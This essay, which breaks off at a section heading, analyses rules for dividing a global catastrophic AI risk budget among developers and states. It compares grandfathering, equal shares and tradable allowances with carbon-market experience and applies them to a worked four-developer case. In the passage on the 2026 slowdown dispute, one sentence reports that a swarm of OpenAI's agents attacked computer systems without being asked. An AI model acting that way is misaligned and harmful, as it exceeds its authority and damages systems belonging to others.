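# Principles for dividing a global catastrophic AI risk budget among developers and states

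## What would it mean to divide a catastrophic risk budget for AI?

A catastrophic risk budget for artificial intelligence is a ceiling on the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe that the world would accept over a stated period, such as a year. No government or international body has adopted one. If the world adopted one, someone would have to decide how much of the total each developer and state may use. That question is separate from how high the ceiling should be. Two countries could agree that a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year is the most anyone should tolerate, and still disagree over whether most of that risk should be allotted to the country with the leading companies or to the country with fifteen times as many people.

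The vocabulary comes from safety engineering, where risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies that definition to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A risk threshold, or risk tolerance, is a limit on the estimated risk that a company or regulator will accept. Older industries set numerical thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

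A catastrophic risk budget for AI is a limit on the total risk from all developers and states. Whoever sets the budget would first define a catastrophe, say as an event that kills a million people, so that risk can be measured by probability alone. They would then choose a period, with a lower limit for a shorter period. A share is the part of the budget that one developer or state may use, and a claimant is a developer or state that asks for a share. A convenient unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, which makes a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year equal to 100 units.

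Shares are useful only if the risks from different developers add up to roughly the total risk, as small independent risks do. Suppose two developers each run an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.9999)², or 0.00019999, while adding the two risks gives 0.0002. The difference, one in 100 million, is the chance that both catastrophes happen, which addition counts twice. American launch regulators relied on the same arithmetic when they simplified their rules for rockets, as Koessler and colleagues describe. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum.

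Adding individual risks together gives an inaccurate total when the probabilities are large. Seven independent one-in-six risks add up to 117 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 72 percent. Adding also fails when the risks depend on each other, as when two developers share the same undetected flaw or skip tests because they are racing each other.

### Proposals for a budget

*Risk Contracts* (SquirrelInHell, 2016), an early proposal posted under a pseudonym on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggested that people and AI systems hold allowances for the risk of destroying the world and trade them as firms trade carbon permits. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough allowance. The post's title calls the idea "crackpot", but the post includes specific rules. Under its sample contract, the holder starts with a 5 × 10⁻¹²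 chance of destroying the world, subtracts the estimated probability for every action, and must never let the balance fall below zero. A holder who transfers some allowance must also deduct the chance that the recipient will break the rules.

In the discussion under the post, SquirrelInHell proposed giving each living person an initial risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, which would not refill. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2016, that comes to 7.5 in a million for all of humanity. The reason for a shared limit was that risks each person finds acceptable can add up to a large one. Someone might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world for an enormous private gain. If a thousand people independently take that chance, the world's chance of survival drops to about 37 percent.

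The commenters were not persuaded, and two of their objections apply to any risk budget. One commenter wrote that carbon emissions are easy to measure, but nobody knows how to measure a probability of one in a trillion, especially when the danger comes from conflict and a threat might raise or lower it. SquirrelInHell answered that upper bounds are enough, and that rocket designers calculate failure rates to decide how many duplicate components to install. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk, and argued that people who price risk by a model tend to take more of whatever risk the model leaves out. The hedge fund seems the closer comparison for AI, because engineers can test rocket components to failure many times, which is impossible with a catastrophe.

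The other objection was that survival should refill the budget. If a person drives to the cinema on Friday and gets home safely, the risk no longer counts on Saturday, and the commenter saw no reason to treat the world's risks differently. SquirrelInHell disagreed, because the allowance in that scheme tracks the fraction of possible futures an action has eliminated. An annual ceiling settles the dispute by convention, since each year begins with a full budget whatever happened in the last one. But the risks still accumulate, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 100 over a century, so a generation that sets an annual ceiling is also making a decision about its successors' risk.

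Climate policy mostly uses the other kind of budget, a stock that is permanently used up. The undated Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* starts with an estimate that, from 2023, humanity could emit about 400 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still limit warming to 1.5°C. It then applies methods for dividing that total to the problem of dividing AI risk. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in forecasting, wrote most of the framework's website with substantial help from the AI model Claude. According to the *About This Site* page, the roughly 100,000 words took a few days, some figures and citations may be wrong, and nobody has validated the recommendations in practice. The site is therefore best used as a catalogue of options.

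In the catalogue's top-down approach, policymakers set an acceptable total for AI risk and split it among sectors. Sectors then divide their shares among organisations, and organisations divide theirs among systems. Shares might follow past deployment (grandfathering), which is simple but rewards whoever is already ahead. They might be equal for every AI system. Organisations with advanced safety teams might get smaller shares because they can do more verification, or everyone might start with present shares and move gradually towards a more principled division. Shares could also be traded under any of these methods. According to Gooen's site, no method is objectively correct and each favours somebody.

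Some of the translations are loose. Equal tonnes per person becomes equal risk per AI system, so the principle no longer divides the budget among people. A company could also double its share by splitting one product into two. The unit changes too. The site's *Delegation Risk Calculator* multiplies the probability of each failure by the damage in dollars and compares the total with a dollar budget. On that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars equals a certain loss of a million dollars. A catastrophic risk budget has to distinguish these cases, so it fixes the severity and counts only the probability.

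Attribution is also harder for AI than for carbon. Regulators can identify who owns a smokestack, but a developer, a company that deploys the model and a user may all contribute to one disaster. For risks that interact, the site's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* page borrows a formula from finance called Euler allocation. If R is the total risk and xᵢ is the amount of activity by developer i, that developer's contribution is xᵢ · ∂R/∂xᵢ, which is the activity multiplied by the rate at which the total risk rises with it. The contributions sum to R only if doubling everyone's activity doubles the total risk. If competition made the risk quadruple instead, the contributions would sum to twice R, and a regulator would need another rule to scale them down.

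More recent proposals would cap computing power instead of risk. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests a cap on the total computing power that developers may use for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits. Developers whose safeguards do well in independent evaluations would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. Cloud providers already meter computing by the hour, so this cap would be far easier to police than a cap on risk. Christoph concedes its weakness: "Compute is not harm." *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market for a different purpose, to reward efficiency so that energy use falls and smaller companies and academics can afford to take part. *CENTRY* (2026) uses "risk budget" in a narrower sense: the sum of the risks that one organisation allows for the datasets, hardware and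 models inside its own AI system.

### Why present limits do not add up to a ceiling

Companies and regulators currently set limits for one developer or one model at a time. Most companies rely on capability thresholds. If a model reaches a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose systemic risk. Neither kind of limit includes a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found no company that expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability. Almost all scored below 10 percent on defining a tolerance at all, and the highest scorer, Meta, received 22 percent. One company, xAI, quantified severity for misuse (more than a hundred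 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks), but it defined no tolerance for loss of control over AI.

Better limits on individual companies would not cap the total risk. If every frontier developer kept its own risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, the total could still approach 1 in 2,000 a year with five developers and 1 in 500 with twenty. Koessler and colleagues (2024) raised the related problem that it is unclear whether a company's risk estimate should account for the systems it expects from competitors. If it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

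*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how total risk can rise unnoticed. Many developers assess only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. The baseline differs between companies and may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes, even as the total risk grows. The paper lists as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that is comparable between developers and captures this accumulation. A global ceiling would reveal the accumulation in principle, but only with a common measure, which the field still lacks.

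The lack of a measure of risk is probably the most serious practical objection to a risk budget. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why risk estimates are so poor. Past incidents supply little data, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement, which both do badly with rare, very large events and with dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a weak grasp of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is scattered, since companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. Once a limit has consequences, companies also have an incentive to underestimate risk and plenty of room to do so. One remedy Koessler and colleagues mention is to have different assessors evaluate different steps of a biological attack, from the idea through acquisition to release, so that none of them judges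 the whole.

They advised that risk thresholds should inform decisions alongside capability thresholds, but should not determine them until the estimates improve. Binding shares would go well beyond that, because a regulator enforcing them would have to distinguish a developer that creates 30 units of risk from one that creates 60, and no current method is that precise. SquirrelInHell's answer is to use upper bounds, which would help only if they were reasonably tight. If the best defensible bound for every developer were 5,000 units, a ceiling of 100 would bar them all from operating, and the bounds would give the regulator no reason to prefer one to another.

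### Whether there is anything to divide

If high estimates of AI risk are right, there may be no tolerable risk to divide. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as before, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average estimate was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities. Assuming cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12 percent, and all 24 risks remained above 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues note that many systems of risk regulation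 would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable.

These numbers far exceed a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year, or 21,000 units, roughly 210 times the whole budget for a single kind of risk. A 5 percent chance over the same period is about 10,000 units a year. If these figures are right, the risk already exceeds the budget many times over, so there is nothing left to divide, and any share above zero allocates risk that the world has declared unacceptable.

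The survey does not quite establish that. Its figures are averages of personal judgement, which Saeri and colleagues distinguish from calibrated frequencies, and nobody asked the experts how likely at least one of the catastrophes was. The 24 risks also include inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, which a budget for frontier developers might leave out, and a loss of $100 billion is small compared with what people usually call a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million, gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Even if all of that risk fell within five years, it would come to between 20 and 700 units a year. The low end fits within a budget of 100 units, but the high end is seven times that budget. Whether anything remains to divide therefore depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe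 and whose estimates the regulator adopts.

If the high estimates are right, a ceiling would at first mean a halt. Once safety work had brought the risk down, regulators would still have to decide who may resume and how much each may do. Frontier development may also carry some minimum risk, however careful the developer. If that minimum is 80 units, a budget of 100 has room for one developer and cannot be usefully split among four. Most rules for division don't fit this case, because they assume that a small share is still worth having.

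### A worked case and five tests

A single case with invented figures makes the rules easier to compare. The world has accepted an annual risk budget of 1 in 10,000, divided into 100 units. Four developers in three states ask for shares.

| Developer | State | State's population | Past risk (units a year) | Share wanted (units) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0.4 billion | 90 | 100 | 1,000 million |
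| B | X | 0.4 billion | 60 | 60 | 600 million |
| C | Y | 1.4 billion | 30 | 30 | 350 million |
| D | Z | 6.2 billion | 0 | 10 | 50 million |

The four developers request 200 units in total, twice the budget. Their past risk comes to 180, so they would exceed the budget even if none of them grew. A, B and C are incumbents, already active at the frontier when the rule takes effect, and D is a newcomer. State X has 5 percent of the people and hosts five-sixths of the past risk. Its two developers have far more users than X has inhabitants, so many of those users must live abroad. State Z has more than three-quarters of the people and a single small developer.

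The case favors the idea of a budget by assuming that a regulator can measure units of risk, that the four risks are independent, and that a developer can use any share, however small. Its ceiling is also loose by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, and a catastrophe here would be far worse.

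Five tests apply to each rule, and the first is fairness. The people who create a risk are seldom the people who bear it. The experts in the Delphi study judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. A global catastrophe would affect the inhabitants of Z whether or not they had used a product from A. A fair rule is one that its supporters could justify to people who bear the risk and receive little or no share, but philosophers and governments disagree about what such a justification must contain.

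Incentives concern how the rule changes claimants' behavior, including in the years before it starts. If shares depend on reported figures, claimants will try to shift those figures in their favor.

Entrenchment is a rule's tendency to preserve or widen the lead of incumbents. Rules that look even-handed can have this tendency. For example, giving A, B, C and D 25 units each would treat them alike but leave nothing for a fifth developer that starts work the following year.

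Measurability concerns the facts that a rule needs besides the risk estimates. A developer's user count is easier to inflate than a state's population, which comes from a census. The benefit to those users is hard to define, let alone audit. It is also difficult to judge what a good safety record implies about rare disasters.

The last test is whether the parties whose cooperation the ceiling requires would accept the rule. If X stays out of the agreement and its developers carry on at 150 units, the total exceeds 100 whatever Y and Z do. If Z stays out, D adds at most 10 units for now. X can therefore demand far more than a share based on its 5 percent of the world's population, and it is most likely to demand the share its developers already use.

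## Should those already taking the risk keep their share?

The least disruptive answer is to let everyone carry on as before, scaled down to fit the ceiling. Grandfathering does this by giving shares in proportion to past activity. If rᵢ is the past risk of developer i, Σrⱼ is the past risk of all developers together and B is the budget, then the developer's share is

sᵢ = (rᵢ / Σrⱼ) × B

In the worked case, A receives 50 units (90/180 × 100), B 33.3, C 16.7 and D none. A, B and C must each cut their risk by 44 percent, which looks even-handed among those three. But State X, with 5 percent of the population, receives 83.3 units, while State Z, with more than three-quarters of the population, receives none.

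The formula needs only data on past risk, but nobody measured that risk at the time. Estimates for earlier years would be even less reliable than present ones, and a developer that expected the rule could inflate its baseline. A regulator might instead use a recorded measure, such as the computing power each developer used for training, but that would give the largest shares to the biggest spenders, even if they had not been the most dangerous.

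### Free allowances for polluters

Most of the experience with grandfathering comes from air pollution. A cap-and-trade programme limits total emissions and issues allowances to emit one ton each, which firms can buy and sell. In the early programmes, governments gave nearly all the allowances to existing polluters for free.

The United States did this for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, under a 1990 law. The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 generating units at 110 power plants. Congress set each unit's allowances by multiplying the heat content of the fuel it had burned in an average year between 1985 and 1987 by a standard emission rate of 2.5 pounds per million British thermal units. A unit that had burned 40 trillion British thermal units a year received allowances for 50,000 tons. If it had been emitting 80,000 tons, its owner had to cut emissions or buy allowances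 for the other 30,000, whereas the owner of a unit that had been emitting 40,000 tons had 10,000 to sell. Owners of plants built later generally had to buy the allowances they needed.

Congress combined grandfathering with a benchmark, which rewarded past size but not past dirtiness. The formula for the worked case is cruder because it bases allowances on past risk itself. Per 100 million users, B created 10 units of past risk and C created 8.6, so grandfathering gives B the larger allowance per 100 million users, 5.6 units compared with 4.8 for C.

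The European Union's Emissions Trading System, a carbon market that opened in 2005, followed past emissions more closely. Member states had to give away at least 95 percent of allowances in the first three years and at least 90 percent in the next five, and their national plans mostly relied on firms' emission records. Power companies profited from this. Suppose a coal plant emits a million tonnes a year and its owner holds a million free allowances, worth €20 each. The owner could shut the plant and sell the allowances for €20 million, so it runs the plant only if the electricity price makes up for the lost sale. If the electricity price rises enough to cover 80 percent of that €20 million, the owner collects an extra €16 million from customers, having paid nothing for the allowances.

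In *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated that power companies passed on between 60 and 100 percent of the cost of carbon in this way. In a 2008 report for WWF, the consultancy Point Carbon put the likely windfall in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy and Poland at €23 billion to €71 billion over the five years to 2012. Carbon prices later fell far enough that the actual windfall was probably lower than this forecast. From 2013, the EU made most power companies buy their allowances. The American sulphur programme caused less of a scandal, partly because state regulators based many electricity prices on what utilities had actually spent, and utilities had spent nothing on free allowances.

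AI developers would resemble the European power companies here, because no regulator sets their prices. If a risk budget limited the supply of frontier AI while demand kept growing, prices would rise and whoever held shares would collect the extra revenue, even if they could not sell the shares. The size of this windfall would depend on what else customers could use, such as older models that create too little risk to need a share.

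### What trading changes

A share of zero need not ban D if shares are tradable. Suppose D could earn $150 million a year from each of 10 units, while A's last 10 units earn A only $100 million each. D can buy those 10 units at, say, $120 million each, leaving both companies better off. A then uses 40 units and D uses 10. If the regulator had given them those amounts at the start, neither would have wanted to trade and each would have used the same number of units, so the initial division affects only whether D pays A $1.2 billion.

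Economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property, meaning that the final use of allowances does not depend on who received them first. The property is politically convenient because a legislature can set the ceiling for the sake of the environment, then hand out allowances to win votes, without raising the total cost of meeting the ceiling. In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011), Hahn and Stavins examined what could make the property fail, including transaction costs, market power, firms that do not minimise their costs, and allowances with conditions attached. They then looked at how existing programmes had performed and found support for the property in some but not all of them.

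The property is hard to test. Firms with many allowances do emit more, but under grandfathering they received many allowances because they were already large emitters. Fowlie and Perloff (2013), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, avoided this problem by studying a southern Californian market for nitrogen oxides. Regulators there had randomly assigned facilities to one of two overlapping compliance cycles, which gave otherwise similar facilities different allocations. Using those random differences to isolate the effect of the allocation, Fowlie and Perloff could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect on a facility's emissions. This does not prove that the effect was zero, but a large effect would be hard to reconcile with the result.

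The same result may not hold for AI. The Californian market had hundreds of facilities, few of which competed directly with each other, and an oil refinery has little reason to avoid selling its spare allowances to a cement works. The four developers in the worked case are in one industry, so A might turn down D's $1.2 billion because D would use the units to take A's customers. State X might also forbid the sale for military reasons, as states already restrict exports of advanced chips. Market power or politics could therefore keep the units where the first division put them.

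If shares cannot be traded, the initial division stands. A share is then a licence to operate, so D's share of zero keeps it out of frontier work. If frontier development carries a minimum risk of 20 units, C's 16.7 units are too few to use, and C cannot sell them. Grandfathering tradable shares mostly transfers money to incumbents, but grandfathering non-tradable shares also determines which companies can work at the frontier and whether a state has any such company.

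Conditions on shares can also do harm. Many European governments took back a plant's emissions allowances when its owner closed it, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. A developer that would lose its share by suspending risky work would likewise have a reason to continue it.

### Why past activity might count

A company that built a business while the law allowed it has some claim to a warning before the law changes. People plan around existing rules, and a government that suddenly upsets those plans treats them badly, even if the new rule is right. Most legal systems make some allowance for this, for instance by giving firms several years to comply.

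For AI, the argument supports a period of adjustment more than a permanent share, and it is weaker the more clearly a company foresaw the rule. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, had wrestled with the technology's risks since its founding and had long argued for regulation. Such a company can hardly say that a limit on risk surprised it. Employees and customers who depend on the company have a better case, though a regulator could protect them without giving the company a lasting right to a particular share.

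The philosopher Luc Bovens offers a deeper defence in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke held that people can come to own unowned land by working it, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere. Early industrial countries used its capacity to absorb emissions when there seemed to be plenty for everyone, and built productive economies on it. When the capacity turned out to be scarce, their claims had to shrink but, in his view, did not vanish. Similarly, someone who has long farmed a piece of common land may have to give up part of it when the village grows, and still have more claim to it than a newcomer.

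The comparison with AI fails at Locke's condition. While land is plentiful, a farmer who fences a field takes nothing that others need. A developer that creates 90 units of risk exposes everyone to that risk from the first unit, whether or not other developers want to create risk of their own. The incumbents were creating 180 units, which is too much even if adopting a ceiling of 100 declares that much risk tolerable and means that past risk below it wronged nobody. Developers' labour produced models, software and expertise, which they would still own under any other rule. A model is worth much less to a company that is not allowed to run it, but a car is also worth less to an owner who loses their licence, and few people think that past driving earns a right to endanger others.

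Carl Knight defends a more modest version, which he calls moderate grandfathering. In *What Is Grandfathering?* (2013), he accepts that other considerations, including basic needs and ability to pay, should also affect emission rights, and he does not think that past use by itself creates a right. He points out in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) that people in high-emitting countries typically find it harder to get down to a given low level of emissions, because their homes, transport and jobs depend on fossil fuels. If justice requires giving more to people who bear heavier burdens, people in these countries should get somewhat more than others who are otherwise in the same position. He thinks the argument matters most when dividing rights among rich countries, where it does not compete with the needs of the very poor.

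Knight's defence applies to AI better than the others. A has a billion users, some of whom will have rebuilt their work around its products, and a sudden cut to A's share would hurt them more than D's absence hurts people who have never used D. A regulator could account for this by averaging grandfathered shares with equal shares. In the worked case, that gives A 37.5 units, B 29.2, C 20.8 and D 12.5, and D's share is more than it asked for. The weight on past activity could then fall each year as people adjusted.

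But the burdens of change are probably smaller and shorter-lived for AI than the ones Knight describes. Replacing a country's power stations takes decades, whereas many of A's users could switch to B's product within days, unless B's own share was too small to serve them. The burdens that concern Knight also fall on people, many of them poorer than A's shareholders. If A's users suffer from the cut, that is a reason to keep services running for them, but someone other than A could run those services.

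### Paying for agreement

Governments mostly chose grandfathering because existing polluters could have blocked the law. Free allowances turned some opponents into supporters, and the independence property suggested that buying their support this way would not harm the environment. The same reasoning applies to a risk budget, because the ceiling cannot hold without State X. The inhabitants of Z may be safer under an unfair division that X will sign than under a fair one that X rejects.

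It is less clear that grandfathering would secure that signature, because X would still have to cut its risk from 150 units to 83.3. Z would receive nothing for signing, and D would have a strong incentive to grow outside the agreement until it was large enough to bargain. Grandfathering bases shares on who can break the ceiling now, so it gives those who may be able to break it in ten years no reason to sign.

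Letting incumbents keep their share may also overcompensate them. *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky, 2010) modelled a carbon market for the United States and found that giving away less than 15 percent of the allowances would generally be enough to prevent losses of profit in the most vulnerable industries. Giving away all of them would leave those industries much better off than before. The 15 percent figure cannot simply be applied to AI, since it depends on how far firms can raise their prices, but an AI incumbent can likewise be compensated without keeping its share. If A's shareholders must have something, the world can give them money and give the units to someone else. A state that wants frontier AI for its security will be harder to compensate with money.

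Such payments also reward the ability to do damage. X gets more than Y because X would do more harm by refusing. That may be a good reason for Y and Z to accept a deal, just as a family may have good reason to pay a ransom, but it does not show that X deserves what it gets.

### Whether incumbents deserve less

In *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009), the political philosopher Simon Caney objects that grandfathering favours those who have done most to cause climate change and leaves too little for the development of the world's poor. In *Just Emissions* (2012), he also argues against any rule that divides emissions in isolation from everything else people have. His reason is that people need food, heating and transport, and need emissions only because those goods currently depend on fossil fuels.

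The complaint that incumbents created the danger is partly that they have left less for everyone else, as past emitters did by using up part of a limited carbon budget. An AI risk budget that resets each year is different, because the 90 units of risk that A created last year mostly take nothing from this year's 100. One exception is a dangerous model whose weights A has published, since nobody can recall the copies. Otherwise, the case for cutting A's share because of the risk it has already created is weaker than the corresponding case against old industrial countries.

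The charge of imposing a risk without consent is stronger for AI than for carbon. For much of the industrial age, people who burned coal did not know they were changing the climate. Frontier developers have discussed catastrophe publicly for years, and the inhabitants of Z had no vote on whether the developers should proceed. A developer could point out that people also drive, fly and build dams without asking everyone they endanger, but governments license those activities, which usually bring some benefit to the people nearby. It would be odd for a developer to claim a right to keep imposing a risk because it had already imposed it without permission. Caney's concern for development also applies, because Z's people may want their own AI for medicine or schooling, and a zero share makes them buy it from those who endangered them.

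This does not imply that incumbents should get less than newcomers. A may be better at frontier work, or safer, and its users may have interests that deserve protection. These are reasons to consider A's present skill, safety and users, but not reasons to give weight to the 90 units themselves. A developer with the same merits and no history would have the same claim.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

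Entrenchment became a public issue in September 2026, during an argument over proposals that did not include a risk budget. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

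On September 12, Amodei published his essay. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for the rest. Amodei stressed that he was not asking companies to halt training.

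Three rivals backed him within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to bend regulation to its own advantage, for instance by making life hard for smaller competitors. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed a system of government approval. He also told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a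 panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability is a poor fit for global catastrophes because no company could pay for a million deaths.

Sacks's dare is a weak test of motive, because a company would refuse to slow down alone whether it wanted to hobble its competitors or sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but expected less careful rivals to overtake it. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can let in evaluators without giving up any of its lead. Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but he cast doubt on the idea that the companies were seeking an advantage by asking why they wanted rules that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

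*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, cites critics who warned that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier companies just as many others were trying to catch up. There is no past AI slowdown to check this prediction against, but it is plausible. It would hold even if every executive involved were sincere, just as the European power companies did not need to plot to get their windfalls.

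### The subscribers' lawsuit

Paying customers have made a related complaint. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition. They say the coordination began in July, when senior employees at several of the companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

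The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. A court might find that Amodei's essay and three rivals' public endorsements of it do not amount to an agreement, but the plaintiffs' distinction is still useful for a risk budget. If governments set the ceiling and the shares by law, companies can comply without a private agreement. If the four largest developers divided the budget among themselves, they would be doing roughly what the plaintiffs describe, and they would find it easiest to agree on the proportions they already have.

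Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements, but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use the exemption to collude and stifle competition. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues instead that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, especially on a coordinated pause. It quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

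In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from voluntary coordination towards legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some form of pacing. Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He also argued that a careful company at the front can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, which is a public-interest argument for letting careful leaders keep their lead. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. By early December, Amodei was proposing that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI,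 2026). Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

### Freezing the ranks or closing the gap

Much of this dispute depends on who has to slow down. Suppose D is 12 months behind A and both improve at the same speed. If both must pause for 90 days, D is still 12 months behind. If the pause applies only above a level of capability that A alone has reached, D closes the gap to nine months. If a regulator halves everyone's speed, D needs 24 months to reach A's present level instead of 12. If it halves only A's speed, D catches up with A after 24 months.

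Amodei's first essay contains both ideas. Among companies, he wrote, coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics who worry about smaller firms are right to notice that this promises to keep companies in their current order. With China, though, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. Slowing down in that way would reduce the American lead and let the followers come closer.

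A ceiling on total risk makes catching up harder than a slowdown does. When only the leaders slow down, D can catch up and the leaders lose only their lead. Under a fixed budget, D's units have to come from the incumbents. At first they give up little. If D gets the 10 units it wants and the incumbents divide the other 90 by past risk, A receives 45, B 30 and C 15. If D later needs 40 units to work at the frontier, the same method leaves A with 30, B with 20 and C with 10. Unless developers find ways to do the same work at less risk, D can catch up only if the incumbents scale back their work.

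## What happens if developers race to build up a record before the rule begins?

A developer that expects grandfathering can increase its future share by taking more risk before the rule starts. Suppose the regulator will base shares on a single baseline year, and C learns this early enough to triple its risk that year from 30 units to 90. The baseline total rises from 180 units to 240. C's share rises from 16.7 units to 37.5, while A's falls to 37.5 and B's to 25. The world also bears 60 extra units of risk, more than half of an annual budget.

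C takes the extra risk for one year but keeps the larger share for as long as the rule lasts. If a unit sells for $120 million a year, as in the earlier example, C's additional 20.8 units are worth $2.5 billion a year. A and B have the same kind of incentive to take extra risk before the rule begins.

| Who triples | Total risk in the baseline year | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
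| Nobody | 180 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| C | 240 | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| A and C | 420 | 64.3 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| A, B and C | 540 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

If A responds to C by tripling its own risk, A ends up with a larger share of the budget than it had at the start, mostly taken from B. B then has to triple its risk too, which returns all three to their original shares. But the world has now spent a year at 540 units of risk, more than five times the ceiling it was about to adopt.

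Under grandfathering, developers with small records gain the most from each extra unit of past risk. One more unit adds about B(R − rᵢ)/R² to a developer's share, where B is the budget, R is all developers' past risk combined, and rᵢ is the developer's own past risk. At the starting figures, that is 0.46 units for C but only 0.28 for A. A newcomer such as D receives nothing unless it creates risk before the rule begins. D could get exactly the 10 units it wants by creating 20 units of risk in the baseline year.

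### Fishing for a quota

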